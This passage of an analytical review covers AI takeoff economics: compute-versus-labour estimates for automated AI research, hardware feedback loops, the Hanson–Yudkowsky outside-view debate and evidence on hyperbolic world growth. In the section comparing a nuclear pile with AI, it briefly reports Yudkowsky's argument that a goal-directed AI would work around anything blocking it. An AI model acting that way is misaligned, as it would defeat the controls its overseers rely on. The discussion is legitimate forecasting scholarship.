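The condition in the last row is so demanding that, if it held, a human research team of constant size could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible. The middle row's condition is demanding too. An explosion requires compute's weight to be below about 17% if r is 1.2, and below about 47% if r is 1.9.

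They then estimated σ from what AI companies had done. Wages have risen a great deal relative to the price of compute, so if companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee. The data are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024.

In the simplest version of the estimate, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily and compute would not block an explosion. But as models get bigger, learning what works at the frontier takes bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model,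 but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data behind it but is less stable than they suggest. They say their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to distinguish from it.

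There is some reason to prefer the second version anyway. If the size of the frontier model didn't matter, adding training compute to the regression should have left the first estimate roughly unchanged, but the estimate fell to about zero.

All of the data also come from a period when people did the research. An estimate based on companies that hired a few thousand people is an unreliable guide to what would happen if millions of AI researchers used the same chips, because σ may change over such a range.

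Eth and Davidson had already noted, in their summary of the paper, that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster as the software improved. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also increase the effective size of the frontier model, which leaves the number of frontier experiments unchanged. Who is right depends on how a developer uses the gains. If it uses every improvement to build a more capable model, the experiments grow along with the model. If it keeps the model's capability the same and reduces the compute it needs, it can run more experiments and more copies of the model. This might be enough for a labour explosion, but the developer would learn less about what works at larger scales.

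AI researchers might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. A constant level of skill at this doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimate, but steady improvement would loosen the hardware limit. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales for some purposes, and that more research might extend this. But small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say more data is needed to settle the question.

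The disagreement over whether frontier experiments are essential matters more than the exact value of r. If they are essential and nobody finds a substitute that uses less compute, software progress on fixed hardware will slow down even at r = 1.9.

### When people still do some of the work

The equation also assumes that AI can do all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and separates two benefits of better technology, which are that AI gets more research done per chip and that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks. As in Davidson's 2023 model, the remaining human tasks limit output, so making AI more efficient at the tasks it already does eventually stops helping.

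Davidson's 2023 guess about how badly human tasks hold up research implies that, if AI labour is abundant, each 1% fall in the human-only share of tasks raises research output by about 3%. Under this guess, if r is 1.5, progress accelerates only if every doubling in the level of technology removes at least 14% of the tasks that people still have to do. The speed at which automation spreads therefore matters as much as r, and there is no good evidence on how fast it would spread near the end, when the remaining tasks are presumably hard to automate. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it describes only the limits set by labour.

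*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds these other limits and a limit on data. A shortage of any one input weakens the loop by which more capable AI speeds up algorithmic research. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly train AI systems on the systems' own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can make a change, run a test and see whether the result improved. It suits biology less, since feedback there is often slow and expensive.

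### Adding the hardware loop

Over a longer period, AI would also improve the chips. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) modelled both software and hardware research in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that automating both fast enough could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

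Jones's equation shows why a second loop, through hardware research, helps so much. If spending on chips is constant, the amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by computation per dollar. If AI does all the research, each doubling of AI labour produces r doublings of software efficiency, plus some number of doublings of computation per dollar from hardware research. Progress accelerates if these two returns add up to more than 1. With Davidson's 2023 figures of 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware, the total is about 6.25. Even if returns to software research were far below 1, hardware could make up the difference.

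With returns this high, full automation might not be necessary. Suppose people still do part of the research, so that doubling AI labour raises total research effort by only a fraction of a doubling. Any fraction above 16% would be enough, because 0.16 × 6.25 is 1. But this assumes that AI labour can always substitute for people, however lopsided the mix becomes. If AI did 16% of the tasks and people remained essential for the rest, Davidson's guess about bottlenecks would imply a one-time rise in research output of at most about 70%. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep taking over more tasks, which is why the speed of automation matters in Chan and colleagues' result.

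The sum of 6.25 also leaves out delays. A better chip design adds no AI labour until the chips are made and installed in a data centre. The hardware loop could keep progress accelerating after software gains run out or experiments become the limit, but each round would take years with today's factories.

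## When can a past event forecast an unprecedented one?

Models of software progress use numbers from years when people did nearly all the research, and forecasters apply those numbers to years when AI would do it. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about when this kind of extrapolation is justified. Hanson reasoned from past revolutions (the outside view), and Yudkowsky reasoned from how a self-improving AI would work (the inside view).

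Hanson didn't much like these labels. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, posted on 19 November, he said that the real choice is between abstractions, which ignore some details of a thing to emphasise others. A hammer's length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil matter for how hard it hits, while its texture and colour matter for how it would look on a wall. A mask with the same texture and colour is similar to the hammer if you want a decoration but not if you want a tool, so no feature is deep or superficial in itself. Hanson took his abstractions from research on innovation and economic growth. He thought that, in those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar enough to the creation of machine minds to be informative.

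Robin Hanson's *Test Near, Apply Far* argues that we should test abstractions on nearby cases before applying them to distant ones. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future. He said they could, and that anyone who doubted the method should test it on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time. Likewise, someone who thinks a new kind of matter fills the voids in the distant universe should first look for it nearby or try to make some. New theories are very easy to invent, so there is little reason to believe one invented just for a distant event. Hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing the ideas of growth economics against data and against each other, but Yudkowsky's ideas had not had comparable testing.

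In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied to the hammer example. He argued that we know not to hold up a hammer in a lightning storm because it fits a category we already have, things that conduct electricity. A category that contains human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI is new, and choosing to group them that way settles most of the argument. He also distinguished two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. You could note that other people who drank it died, or you could work out from his biochemistry that a chemical in hemlock will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles, even if you had never seen that happen. Yudkowsky wanted the second kind of reasoning for AI.

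But the hemlock example also satisfies Hanson's rule. The chemist can predict something new because chemists have tested their theory on many other molecules. Nobody had a theory of self-improving minds that had been tested as thoroughly.

Yudkowsky then asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson admitted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule can therefore fail for the events that matter most. But Yudkowsky had made a similar admission a few weeks earlier, writing that if he had watched the first self-copying molecule appear, he might have expected it to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

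### When a trend stops being a guide

In *The Weak Inside View*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky argued that a trend is more reliable while its causes stay the same. Extrapolating Moore's Law from 2008 to 2015 will probably work, because the same kind of engineers will be doing the same kind of work. Extrapolating it past the arrival of superintelligence assumes that the pace will stay the same after its cause has changed. House prices had recently shown that a long trend can break even without any great change in its causes. For cases like AI, he thought we could often predict the direction of the change but not its size, so he would say that progress should speed up but not that the doubling time should halve.

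Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared this to the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed stopped doing so to push unemployment lower, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the trade-off shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded that predicting a new policy's effects requires modeling what the policy won't change, such as people's preferences and available technology.

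Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same Moore's Law trend. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as the cause of the engineers' work rather than its result. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubted that they would still need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips.

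A commenter called Russell defended Kurzweil's chart by arguing that chip designers already use more computing power with each generation, and need it just to keep the same pace, because they have used up the easier improvements. He added that people who bet on progress being faster or slower than Moore's Law had generally been wrong. His argument is a good reason to trust the trend while the help from computers grows gradually. But it would justify the chart only if chip design became a million times harder just as the engineers became a million times faster, and Russell gave no reason to expect that.

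### Moore's Law with the engineers on the chips

In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, posted on 4 December, Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether Moore's Law would have gone differently after 1970 if computers had become able that year to run the equivalent of a human researcher in real time. He also asked which well-tested abstractions Hanson would use to find the answer.

Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he called an early and crude attempt. The paper used learning by doing, one of the simplest models in growth economics, in which productivity rises with practice. If machines can do the work, adding machines increases output and practice, so productivity rises faster.

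Yudkowsky objected that the paper didn't consider minds faster than human ones. As he understood it, the model took Moore's Law as a given, a fixed rate at which machine labour got cheaper, so it couldn't show whether Moore's Law itself would change. Hanson answered that economists start with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. He said a model with only speed would have to assume that everything else stayed constant.

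Yudkowsky didn't think the speed and number of researchers should be combined into one quantity, because adding people can't always make work go faster. He argued that if chips became a hundred times as fast, a company could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or choose a mix. Since it would choose whatever worked best, the effect had to be at least as strong as that of running the same researchers a hundred times as fast. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed differently from their number.

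If researchers duplicate one another's work as much as in the earlier examples of software research (λ = 0.8), having 100 times as many of them makes progress about 40 times as fast. Running the same researchers 100 times as fast would make progress 100 times as fast, provided their experiments and equipment kept up. So Yudkowsky was right that extra speed helps more than extra researchers, though in this example only by a factor of 2.5.

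He worked out his own answer the next day in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. First he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, in sealed boxes so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guessed that the next doubling would take perhaps seventeen months instead of eighteen, because computer speed isn't what holds the engineers back. Then he imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, along with the rest of the economy. In that case, chips six doublings ahead would make everything go 64 times as fast.

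If the engineers run on the chips they design, each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's toy model. If the first doubling had begun at the start of 1970 and taken eighteen months, the formula would reach infinity at the end of 1972. Obstacles don't change the curve much. After eight doublings, an obstacle that would have held up human engineers for ten years would hold up engineers running on the chips for two weeks.

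Yudkowsky said the model was "not the tiniest bit realistic", and Hanson called it extremely stark. But it does illustrate that the history of chips fits two ideas equally well, one that progress depends on calendar time and the other that it depends on how much time engineers spend thinking. The data can't distinguish them because engineers have always thought at about the same speed. Anyone who prefers the second idea does so because of what they know about how people design chips.

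But chips may have improved exponentially because companies spent exponentially more on them, a possibility Yudkowsky had mentioned himself. This weakens his 2013 argument that if chips became harder to improve fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made less than exponential progress, which is not what happened. That argument holds only if research effort stayed constant. Suppose each doubling of total research effort improved chips by half a doubling. An industry that doubled its effort every year would still double the performance of its chips every two years, but engineers running on those chips would not set off an explosion.

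Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds because the measured return on semiconductor research is roughly five doublings for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of one. This is the sort of relation, measured over decades, that Hanson wanted people to rely on. But a high return on research doesn't make the rest of the economy run faster. If building factories and testing chips at the usual speed took up half of the eighteen months, engineers who thought a hundred times as fast would cut the cycle only to about nine months. Yudkowsky had assumed that robots would speed up along with the engineers.

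Hanson's answer showed only that economists had a model they could apply to the question. He didn't say how much faster Moore's Law would have gone, and no one had tested the model on an economy of machine workers. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions you can add to a standard model before it counts as a new abstraction, and he wanted the same answer to apply to his own models. Hanson's preference for the simplest standard version is a sensible way to start building a model, but it doesn't show how far a tested model can be extended.

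Yudkowsky also doubted that testing had supported as much of growth economics as Hanson thought. In one family of models, new ideas come from combining old ones, for example three at a time. A hundred ideas can combine in about 160,000 ways and a thousand in about 166 million, so there are soon far more possible ideas than people to explore them. The rest of the theory depends only on this surplus. Any other account of where ideas come from would fit the data equally well if it also produced a surplus, so a good fit is no evidence that ideas come from combinations. Hanson asked whether he should conclude that the whole field was useless, or that Yudkowsky's untested abstractions were just as good. The criticism shows neither, but it does show that a forecaster can rely only on the parts of a model that the data have constrained.

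### Two readings of farming

Hanson was interested in farming because growth suddenly became about a hundred times as fast, and he used "farming" to mean whatever caused that change at that time.

Yudkowsky agreed that farming was a turning point, but he thought it mattered because it led to writing and specialisation. He argued that a hundred times as many people would not have produced a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing and telephones. He suspected that going from a hundred farmers who occasionally think about a subject to one person who spends a lifetime on it is a bigger step than going from one hunter-gatherer to those hundred farmers.

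Yudkowsky's earlier post *The First World Takeover* includes a thought experiment that shows why he didn't want to measure progress by output. Suppose the first self-copying molecules had made a few tons of themselves, and you replaced them all with a few dozen modern cells. Evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, but the total mass of life would collapse, so the change would look like a disaster if you measured only mass. The mass would recover after a handful of doublings.

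Hanson replied that writing was part of the changes that came with farming, but that it was historically implausible as the main cause of faster growth. He thought specialisation was a more promising candidate, though still hard to see. The dates support him on writing, because in his own fit farming had largely taken over by about 3600 BC, a few centuries before the earliest known writing.

But Yudkowsky was really trying to explain the growth of knowledge, not output, so his measure and Hanson's lead to different forecasts. If output is the right measure, farming belongs with industry, and the size of those two jumps is some guide to the size of the next. If the growth of knowledge is the right measure, farming is an example of one development leading to others and can't be used to make a numerical forecast. Output has the advantage that people can estimate it, however roughly, for the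 distant past, whereas nobody has a unit for the growth of knowledge.

### Whose outside view?

The argument for outside views comes from psychology. Researchers asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping, and found that people predicted less accurately when they planned it in detail, which is an inside view. They would have done better to take an outside view and ask when they finished last year. In his June 2008 post, Hanson warned that people keep taking inside views even after hearing this argument, because doing so lets them show off their knowledge, and that readers should expect excuses for why AI was an exception.

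In his 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objected that people used the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, to dismiss other arguments as well as to make estimates. Last year's holiday shopping is a good guide to this year's because the shopper, the shops and the holiday are nearly the same, but farming and self-improving AI have much less in common.

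Yudkowsky also complained that people choose different classes of past events and get different answers. Kurzweil used Moore's Law, and Hanson used the transitions to farming and industry. A commenter on the blog LessWrong put the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. If he had to choose, Yudkowsky would use the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design. He argued that two people who disagree about causes can look for evidence about those causes, but he didn't know what to do when two people each had an outside view and both expected him to accept it.

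Hanson thought this was unfair. He said he had done far more than project from the last three jumps, and had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. He agreed that inside and outside views differ in degree, and said the important question was how well grounded each side's abstractions were. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussions, but stood by his criticism of that particular passage. Another commenter pointed out that outside views work for more than homework and shopping. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple models generally beat experts at forecasting political events, which differ a good deal from one another.

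It is probably best to treat each competing class as weak evidence. Yudkowsky came close to this in 2013, when he listed many relations between effort and results and pointed out that all of them were true at once. Chess programs, for example, gain little from extra computing power but a lot from better algorithms. Deep Rybka 3, running on about a fifth of the computing power of IBM's Deep Blue, had a rating about 500 points higher. He argued that counting how many historical curves were explosive reveals little about AI, because AI's curve isn't a random draw from past ones. The list is more useful for showing which kinds of investment have produced good returns. This also partly answers Hanson's objection about hockey-stick business plans.

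### The same tests for both comparisons

Hanson had at most three past speed-ups as evidence. Physicists have observed a great many chain reactions, but none involved minds. The nearest case Yudkowsky had was human evolution, which happened once. In a 2013 footnote, Yudkowsky said he meant the nuclear pile only as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy. If so, the number of observed chain reactions doesn't matter, and the case for a FOOM has to rest on his other evidence.

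Neither comparison shares much of its mechanism with AI. Hanson grouped farming and industry by their effect on growth, and he thought the next jump would come from machines replacing human labour, which caused neither of the earlier jumps. A nuclear pile and a self-improving AI both have a loop in which each round can cause more than one further round. But Yudkowsky noted that a pile's bricks won't try to push a control rod back out, whereas an AI with a goal would look for a way round anything that blocked it. Getting round obstacles could make AI progress faster than the comparison suggests, while running out of easy improvements would make it slower.

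Yudkowsky also used k in 2013 to describe the whole range of opinion. With k below 1, AI research fizzles out. With k slightly above 1, it makes the world economy grow gradually faster, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. With k well above 1, it explodes. Terms from nuclear chain reactions can therefore describe Hanson's forecast as easily as Yudkowsky's, so using them is no reason to expect a FOOM.

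Economic growth modes give a much more testable forecast than the nuclear chain reaction, because Hanson used them to predict a doubling time. Yudkowsky complained that nobody could know enough to say that the next doubling time would be between a month and a year, then admitted that "I don't know, so you can't know either" was a suspicious argument. He also conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. His own view ruled out some outcomes but did not predict a speed that anyone could check.

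Later models of takeoff combine Hanson's growth economics with Yudkowsky's feedback loop. They are easier to test than either comparison, but the Lucas critique also applies to them. Whitfill and Wu's estimate, for example, uses data from companies that employed human researchers. However, economists could repeat that estimate as AI takes over more of the research, which nobody can do with the Industrial Revolution.

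## Does the economic record show jumps or steady acceleration?

Hanson's forecast depends on world history dividing into a few eras of steady growth, with a large jump in the growth rate between them. Other researchers see one long acceleration in the same record, with farming and industry as its steeper stretches. If they are right, there are no separate growth modes to compare, and the record suggests hyperbolic growth rather than another era of steady growth.

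### More people, more ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave the steady-acceleration view its standard form by combining two assumptions. The first is that using an idea doesn't use it up, so a larger population, which has more inventors, improves everyone's technology faster. The second, from Malthus, is that population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence, so technology determines how many people the world can feed.

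Suppose output is A × P^α, where P is population, A is technology and α is below 1 because land is limited. If income per person stays at subsistence, a 1% improvement in technology raises population by 1/(1 − α)%. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to P. Population then grows hyperbolically, meaning its percentage growth rate is also proportional to P and doubles when the population doubles.

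Kremer used estimates of world population since one million BC to test whether larger populations grow faster. DeLong, summarising the results, says that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population until 1950. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of the world population curve.

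The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied the same idea to output in the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses DeLong's estimates to list how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |
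| not finished when he wrote | more than 20 |

Christiano left out DeLong's extra factor of four for new kinds of goods, which Hanson had kept. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also left it out, and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in line with the size of the economy. This finding adds little independent support because it uses the same data.

Growth had been slowing for forty years, but Christiano still thought acceleration would probably resume at some point. In one scenario he described, the economy doubles over the ten years to 2035, then in five years, two years and one year, though he allowed that the sequence might start decades later. A reader replied that growth may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 and had doubled three times since, but was now growing by only about 3.5% a year. The reader could find no earlier case in which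 growth was slower after three doublings.

### A model with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, turned the acceleration reading into a statistical model. He wrote the paper in June 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, so the data stop in 2019. In outline, the model is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is gross world product, s measures how well reinvested output raises growth, and δ is usually negative, to allow for losses such as forgotten knowledge. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's model. Any B above 0 makes growth accelerate and, if nothing interrupts it, sends output to infinity at a finite date.

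The shocks affect later output. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, there is less output to reinvest at every later date. Roodman therefore predicted each observation from the one before it, and looked for the values of B and the other parameters that made the actual sequence most probable.

His preferred data are 36 estimates of gross world product, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. They combine population figures, mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, with estimates of income per person by the economic historian Angus Maddison. He gave the oldest estimates about a third as much weight as the newest.

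The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. In projections from 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Roodman doesn't think output will become infinite. He suggests that AI might greatly increase it, or that growth might destroy something the economy depends on, such as natural resources. When he changed a simulation so that economic activity used up resources, output took off and then fell to zero.

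The tiny probability describes the model more than the world, because the calculation rests on the assumption that the equation will still hold at levels of output nobody has seen. The results also depend on where the series starts. When Roodman began at one million BC, the model gave humanity a 97.8% chance of never taking off. When he used DeLong's series, ending in 2000, the median year for infinite output was 2022.

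### The slowdown since 1960

Roodman's model fit two periods badly. Output exceeded its predictions by growing margins in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and growth since 1960 has fallen increasingly short of them. If shocks are ignored, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 would be growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. If the same curve started from that rate, it would reach infinity about twenty years later, in the late 2060s.

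For the period since 1950, he also preferred one observation every ten years to annual figures, which contain short swings away from the trend and back. He thought these swings would make the estimate of B too low. Using the ten-year observations moves the median year from 2060 to 2041 in the series that starts in one million BC.

The most likely reason for the slowdown is that rising income stopped increasing population growth, as it does in Kremer's loop. Richer societies once had more surviving children, but births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. Roodman's model has a single variable, so it can't represent this change. Fitted to population alone, it gives a median explosion year of 2175.

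Roodman finds steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. In a model where reinvested output increases every input, including technology and population, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. He therefore could not rule out that the steady growth of the past two centuries is a temporary departure from the longer trend, though he allowed that it might instead be the start of a slower trend.

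### Eight parameters and 54 points

Hanson's two formulas fit his 54 data points with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. This is weaker evidence for separate eras than it appears, because each of his formulas has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has about three. His sum of four exponentials has four growth rates and four starting levels, and his preferred formula has three rates, three levels and two powers. In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Christiano argued that a model with twice as many parameters should fit much better even if it is wrong.

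The hunting era shows how little the fit can prove. Hanson had only two estimates from before 10,000 BC, so his curve was almost bound to fit that era. Growing from the earlier estimate, ten thousand people around two million BC, to four million in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is the doubling time in his four-term sum.

Roodman doubts both estimates. The first comes from genetic evidence about the size of the group modern people descend from, and other humans may have been alive at the time. The second seems to contain an arithmetic error. Kenneth Weiss, who published it, multiplied 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre. That gives 9.65 million people, not the half a million that Hanson used for 750,000 BC. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper was wrong. With the corrected figure, the human population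 would have shrunk by more than half between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC, and there would be no steady hunting mode.

The errors of 1.7% and 1.8% are also much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. Roodman used error ranges of 25% either way for 1700 and 75% for the year 1, so a curve within 2% of such estimates is probably much closer to them than they are to the true values. The hyperbola must also fit the well-measured recent decades poorly, since it reaches infinity in 2004. If B were 1, such a curve would have risen 3.5-fold in the 1990s alone. The gap between the fits therefore partly reflects the slowdown since the 1960s, which nobody disputes.

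Roodman made a more general complaint in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He argued that we can't judge how well a curve fits without specifying how its errors should behave, because with a vague enough error term, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline fits. The usual test is whether each error is independent of the one before. Hanson attributed most of his errors to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring errors probably tend to have the same sign.

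Roodman's model has a similar problem. When fitted to the data up to 1700, it implied only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. He concluded that the noise in his model could not fully account for the bursts of growth, and that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". His test gave some support to Hanson's reading that growth came in jumps, even though his model assumes steady acceleration.

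### Hanson's forecast for 2020

Hanson's preferred fit made a prediction about the following decades that we can now check. The industrial mode, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, would become dominant in 2020. The transition would be so gradual that there would be no jump that year, only a steady rise in growth from about 4% a year in 1965 to 5.1% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2020.

| World output, 2000 to 2019 | Total growth | Average per year |
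|---|---|---|
| Hanson's preferred fit | 2.7-fold | 5.4% |
| Hanson's sum of four exponentials | 2.4-fold | 4.6% |
| Roodman's figures | 2.0-fold | 3.7% |

Growth slowed, whereas the preferred fit predicted that it would speed up, so the fit is wrong about the direction as well as the amount. Part of the gap comes from DeLong's adjustment for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year if spread evenly over two centuries. Including it would bring actual growth to about 2.3-fold. That nearly matches the plain sum, in which industry doubles output every 15 years, but is still well short of the preferred fit.

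Other measures give even slower growth. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) gives 2.6% a year for the first decade of this century, and *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015), using World Bank data, gives 2.7% for 2014. These figures are probably lower because they convert incomes at market exchange rates, which give less weight to fast-growing poor countries than Maddison's method does. In the 2015 paper, the growth rate levels off towards a constant, which would mean ordinary exponential growth from now on.

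The plain sum's success means that an industrial mode with a steady doubling time of 15 to 20 years still describes recent history reasonably well. But there is no sign of the six-year mode that Hanson started from when he forecast that the next mode would double output about every two weeks.

### How good are the ancient numbers?

Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for hyperbolic growth before the twentieth century and found very little. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He was confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thought this could have been a single change rather than part of a trend going back thousands of years.

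Agreement between population estimates for the distant past is weak evidence that they are accurate. The estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman says their sources are not independent, because researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), research for the book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Maddison also drew heavily on the McEvedy and Jones atlas for his estimates before 1500.

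Small errors in the population estimates would matter a great deal. DeLong reports 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies faster growth after the year 1 than before it. If the true number for the year 1 was 231 million, which is 36% higher and well within the range of error, population grew at the same average rate in both periods. Without that acceleration, there is little evidence of a hyperbolic trend between the start of farming and 1500.

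Christiano accepted this point but didn't change his mind about acceleration. He argued that the period since 1500 has the best data, and that growth accelerated continuously through much of it. Garfinkel answered that these data are poor too, since estimates of China's population still differed by up to 15% in the 1970s. He also thought that much of the rise in population after 1500 came from a one-off event, the spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

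Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about whether history divides naturally into eras. Garfinkel pointed out that industrial societies differ from farming ones in many ways, including energy, transport, education, law and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something explains why they all changed together. He thought the switch from foraging to farming was a better candidate for a real jump.

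Roodman thought Garfinkel had used the wrong test, because Garfinkel mostly asked whether B is 1, while any B above 0 leads to a singularity. Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 gave a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which rules out Kremer's value but is compatible with both exponential growth and a substantial acceleration. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the accelerating trend a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past data, though he has used that trend in his own argument about AI.

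### Growth by equal steps

Both readings assume that growth within an era is at least exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, has grown more slowly than that. In the paper's additive model, productivity rises by about the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. (Callum Jones is not the Charles Jones whose equation the software models use.)

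Every year since 1947, US productivity has risen by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. This was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% once productivity had doubled, and about 1% after sixty years. Economists have spent decades trying to explain this slowdown, but an additive model, in which productivity rises by the same amount each year, predicts it. Jones and colleagues fitted additive and exponential models to data from 1947–83 and used them to forecast 1984–2019. The exponential model predicted far too much growth.

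A comparison of forecasts made ten years ahead, using data since 1890, was inconclusive until about 1960. By 2022 it strongly favoured the additive model, even with a strong prior for the exponential one. In a group of 23 countries, the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger.

The record also has jumps when growth is modeled as additive. Around 1930, the amount added to US productivity each year rose from about 0.02 to 0.07 (on a scale where productivity in 1890 is 1), and neither the additive nor the exponential model could have predicted this. The result resembles Hanson's eras, except that growth within each era is linear instead of exponential. But the jump is much smaller than those between Hanson's eras, with percentage growth rising only from about 1.5% to 2%.

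Jones and colleagues conclude that the size of the next step hardly depends on how advanced technology already is. In the equation from the software models, this would mean that β is 1 and r is at most 1, so AI software could not speed up its own progress on fixed hardware. However, software efficiency has been at least tripling every year, which is nothing like growth by equal steps, so a result about whole economies may not apply to software. The result also concerns productivity, whereas world output depends on population and capital too.

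### What each reading implies for AI

If additive growth continues, AI might be another technology that increases the amount added to productivity each year. A change as large as the one in the 1930s would raise US productivity growth from about 1% to about 3.5% a year. Productivity would then take nearly thirty years to double, which would matter greatly for economic policy but would not be a takeoff. But the estimate is based only on economies in which people did the research, so it can't show what would happen if companies could copy their researchers.

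If growth comes in jumps, the slowdown since 1960 is little evidence for or against an approaching jump, because growth within an old mode is a poor guide to when a new one will begin. Once a new mode began, growth would rise above its usual range within a few years and settle at a much faster rate. Roodman pointed out that the same logic implies further jumps. After a mode that doubles output in days, the next could arrive within days and double output in seconds, so a series of jumps, like steady acceleration, ends in something like a singularity.

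Acceleration can resume only if extra output again leads to more researchers, which is the link in Kremer's loop that broke. AI could restore that link, because a company can turn extra output into machine researchers without waiting for the population to grow. The software models have the same loop, with chips in place of people. In Christiano's sketch, output doubles in ten years, then five, then two, then one, so about seventeen years of unusual growth would come before the one-year doubling.

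Christiano also described how a gradual process could look like a jump. If the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth when it makes up a tenth of the economy, and a year or two later it adds 10. Hanson's plain sum of exponentials behaves the same way.

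## How long one round of the feedback loop takes

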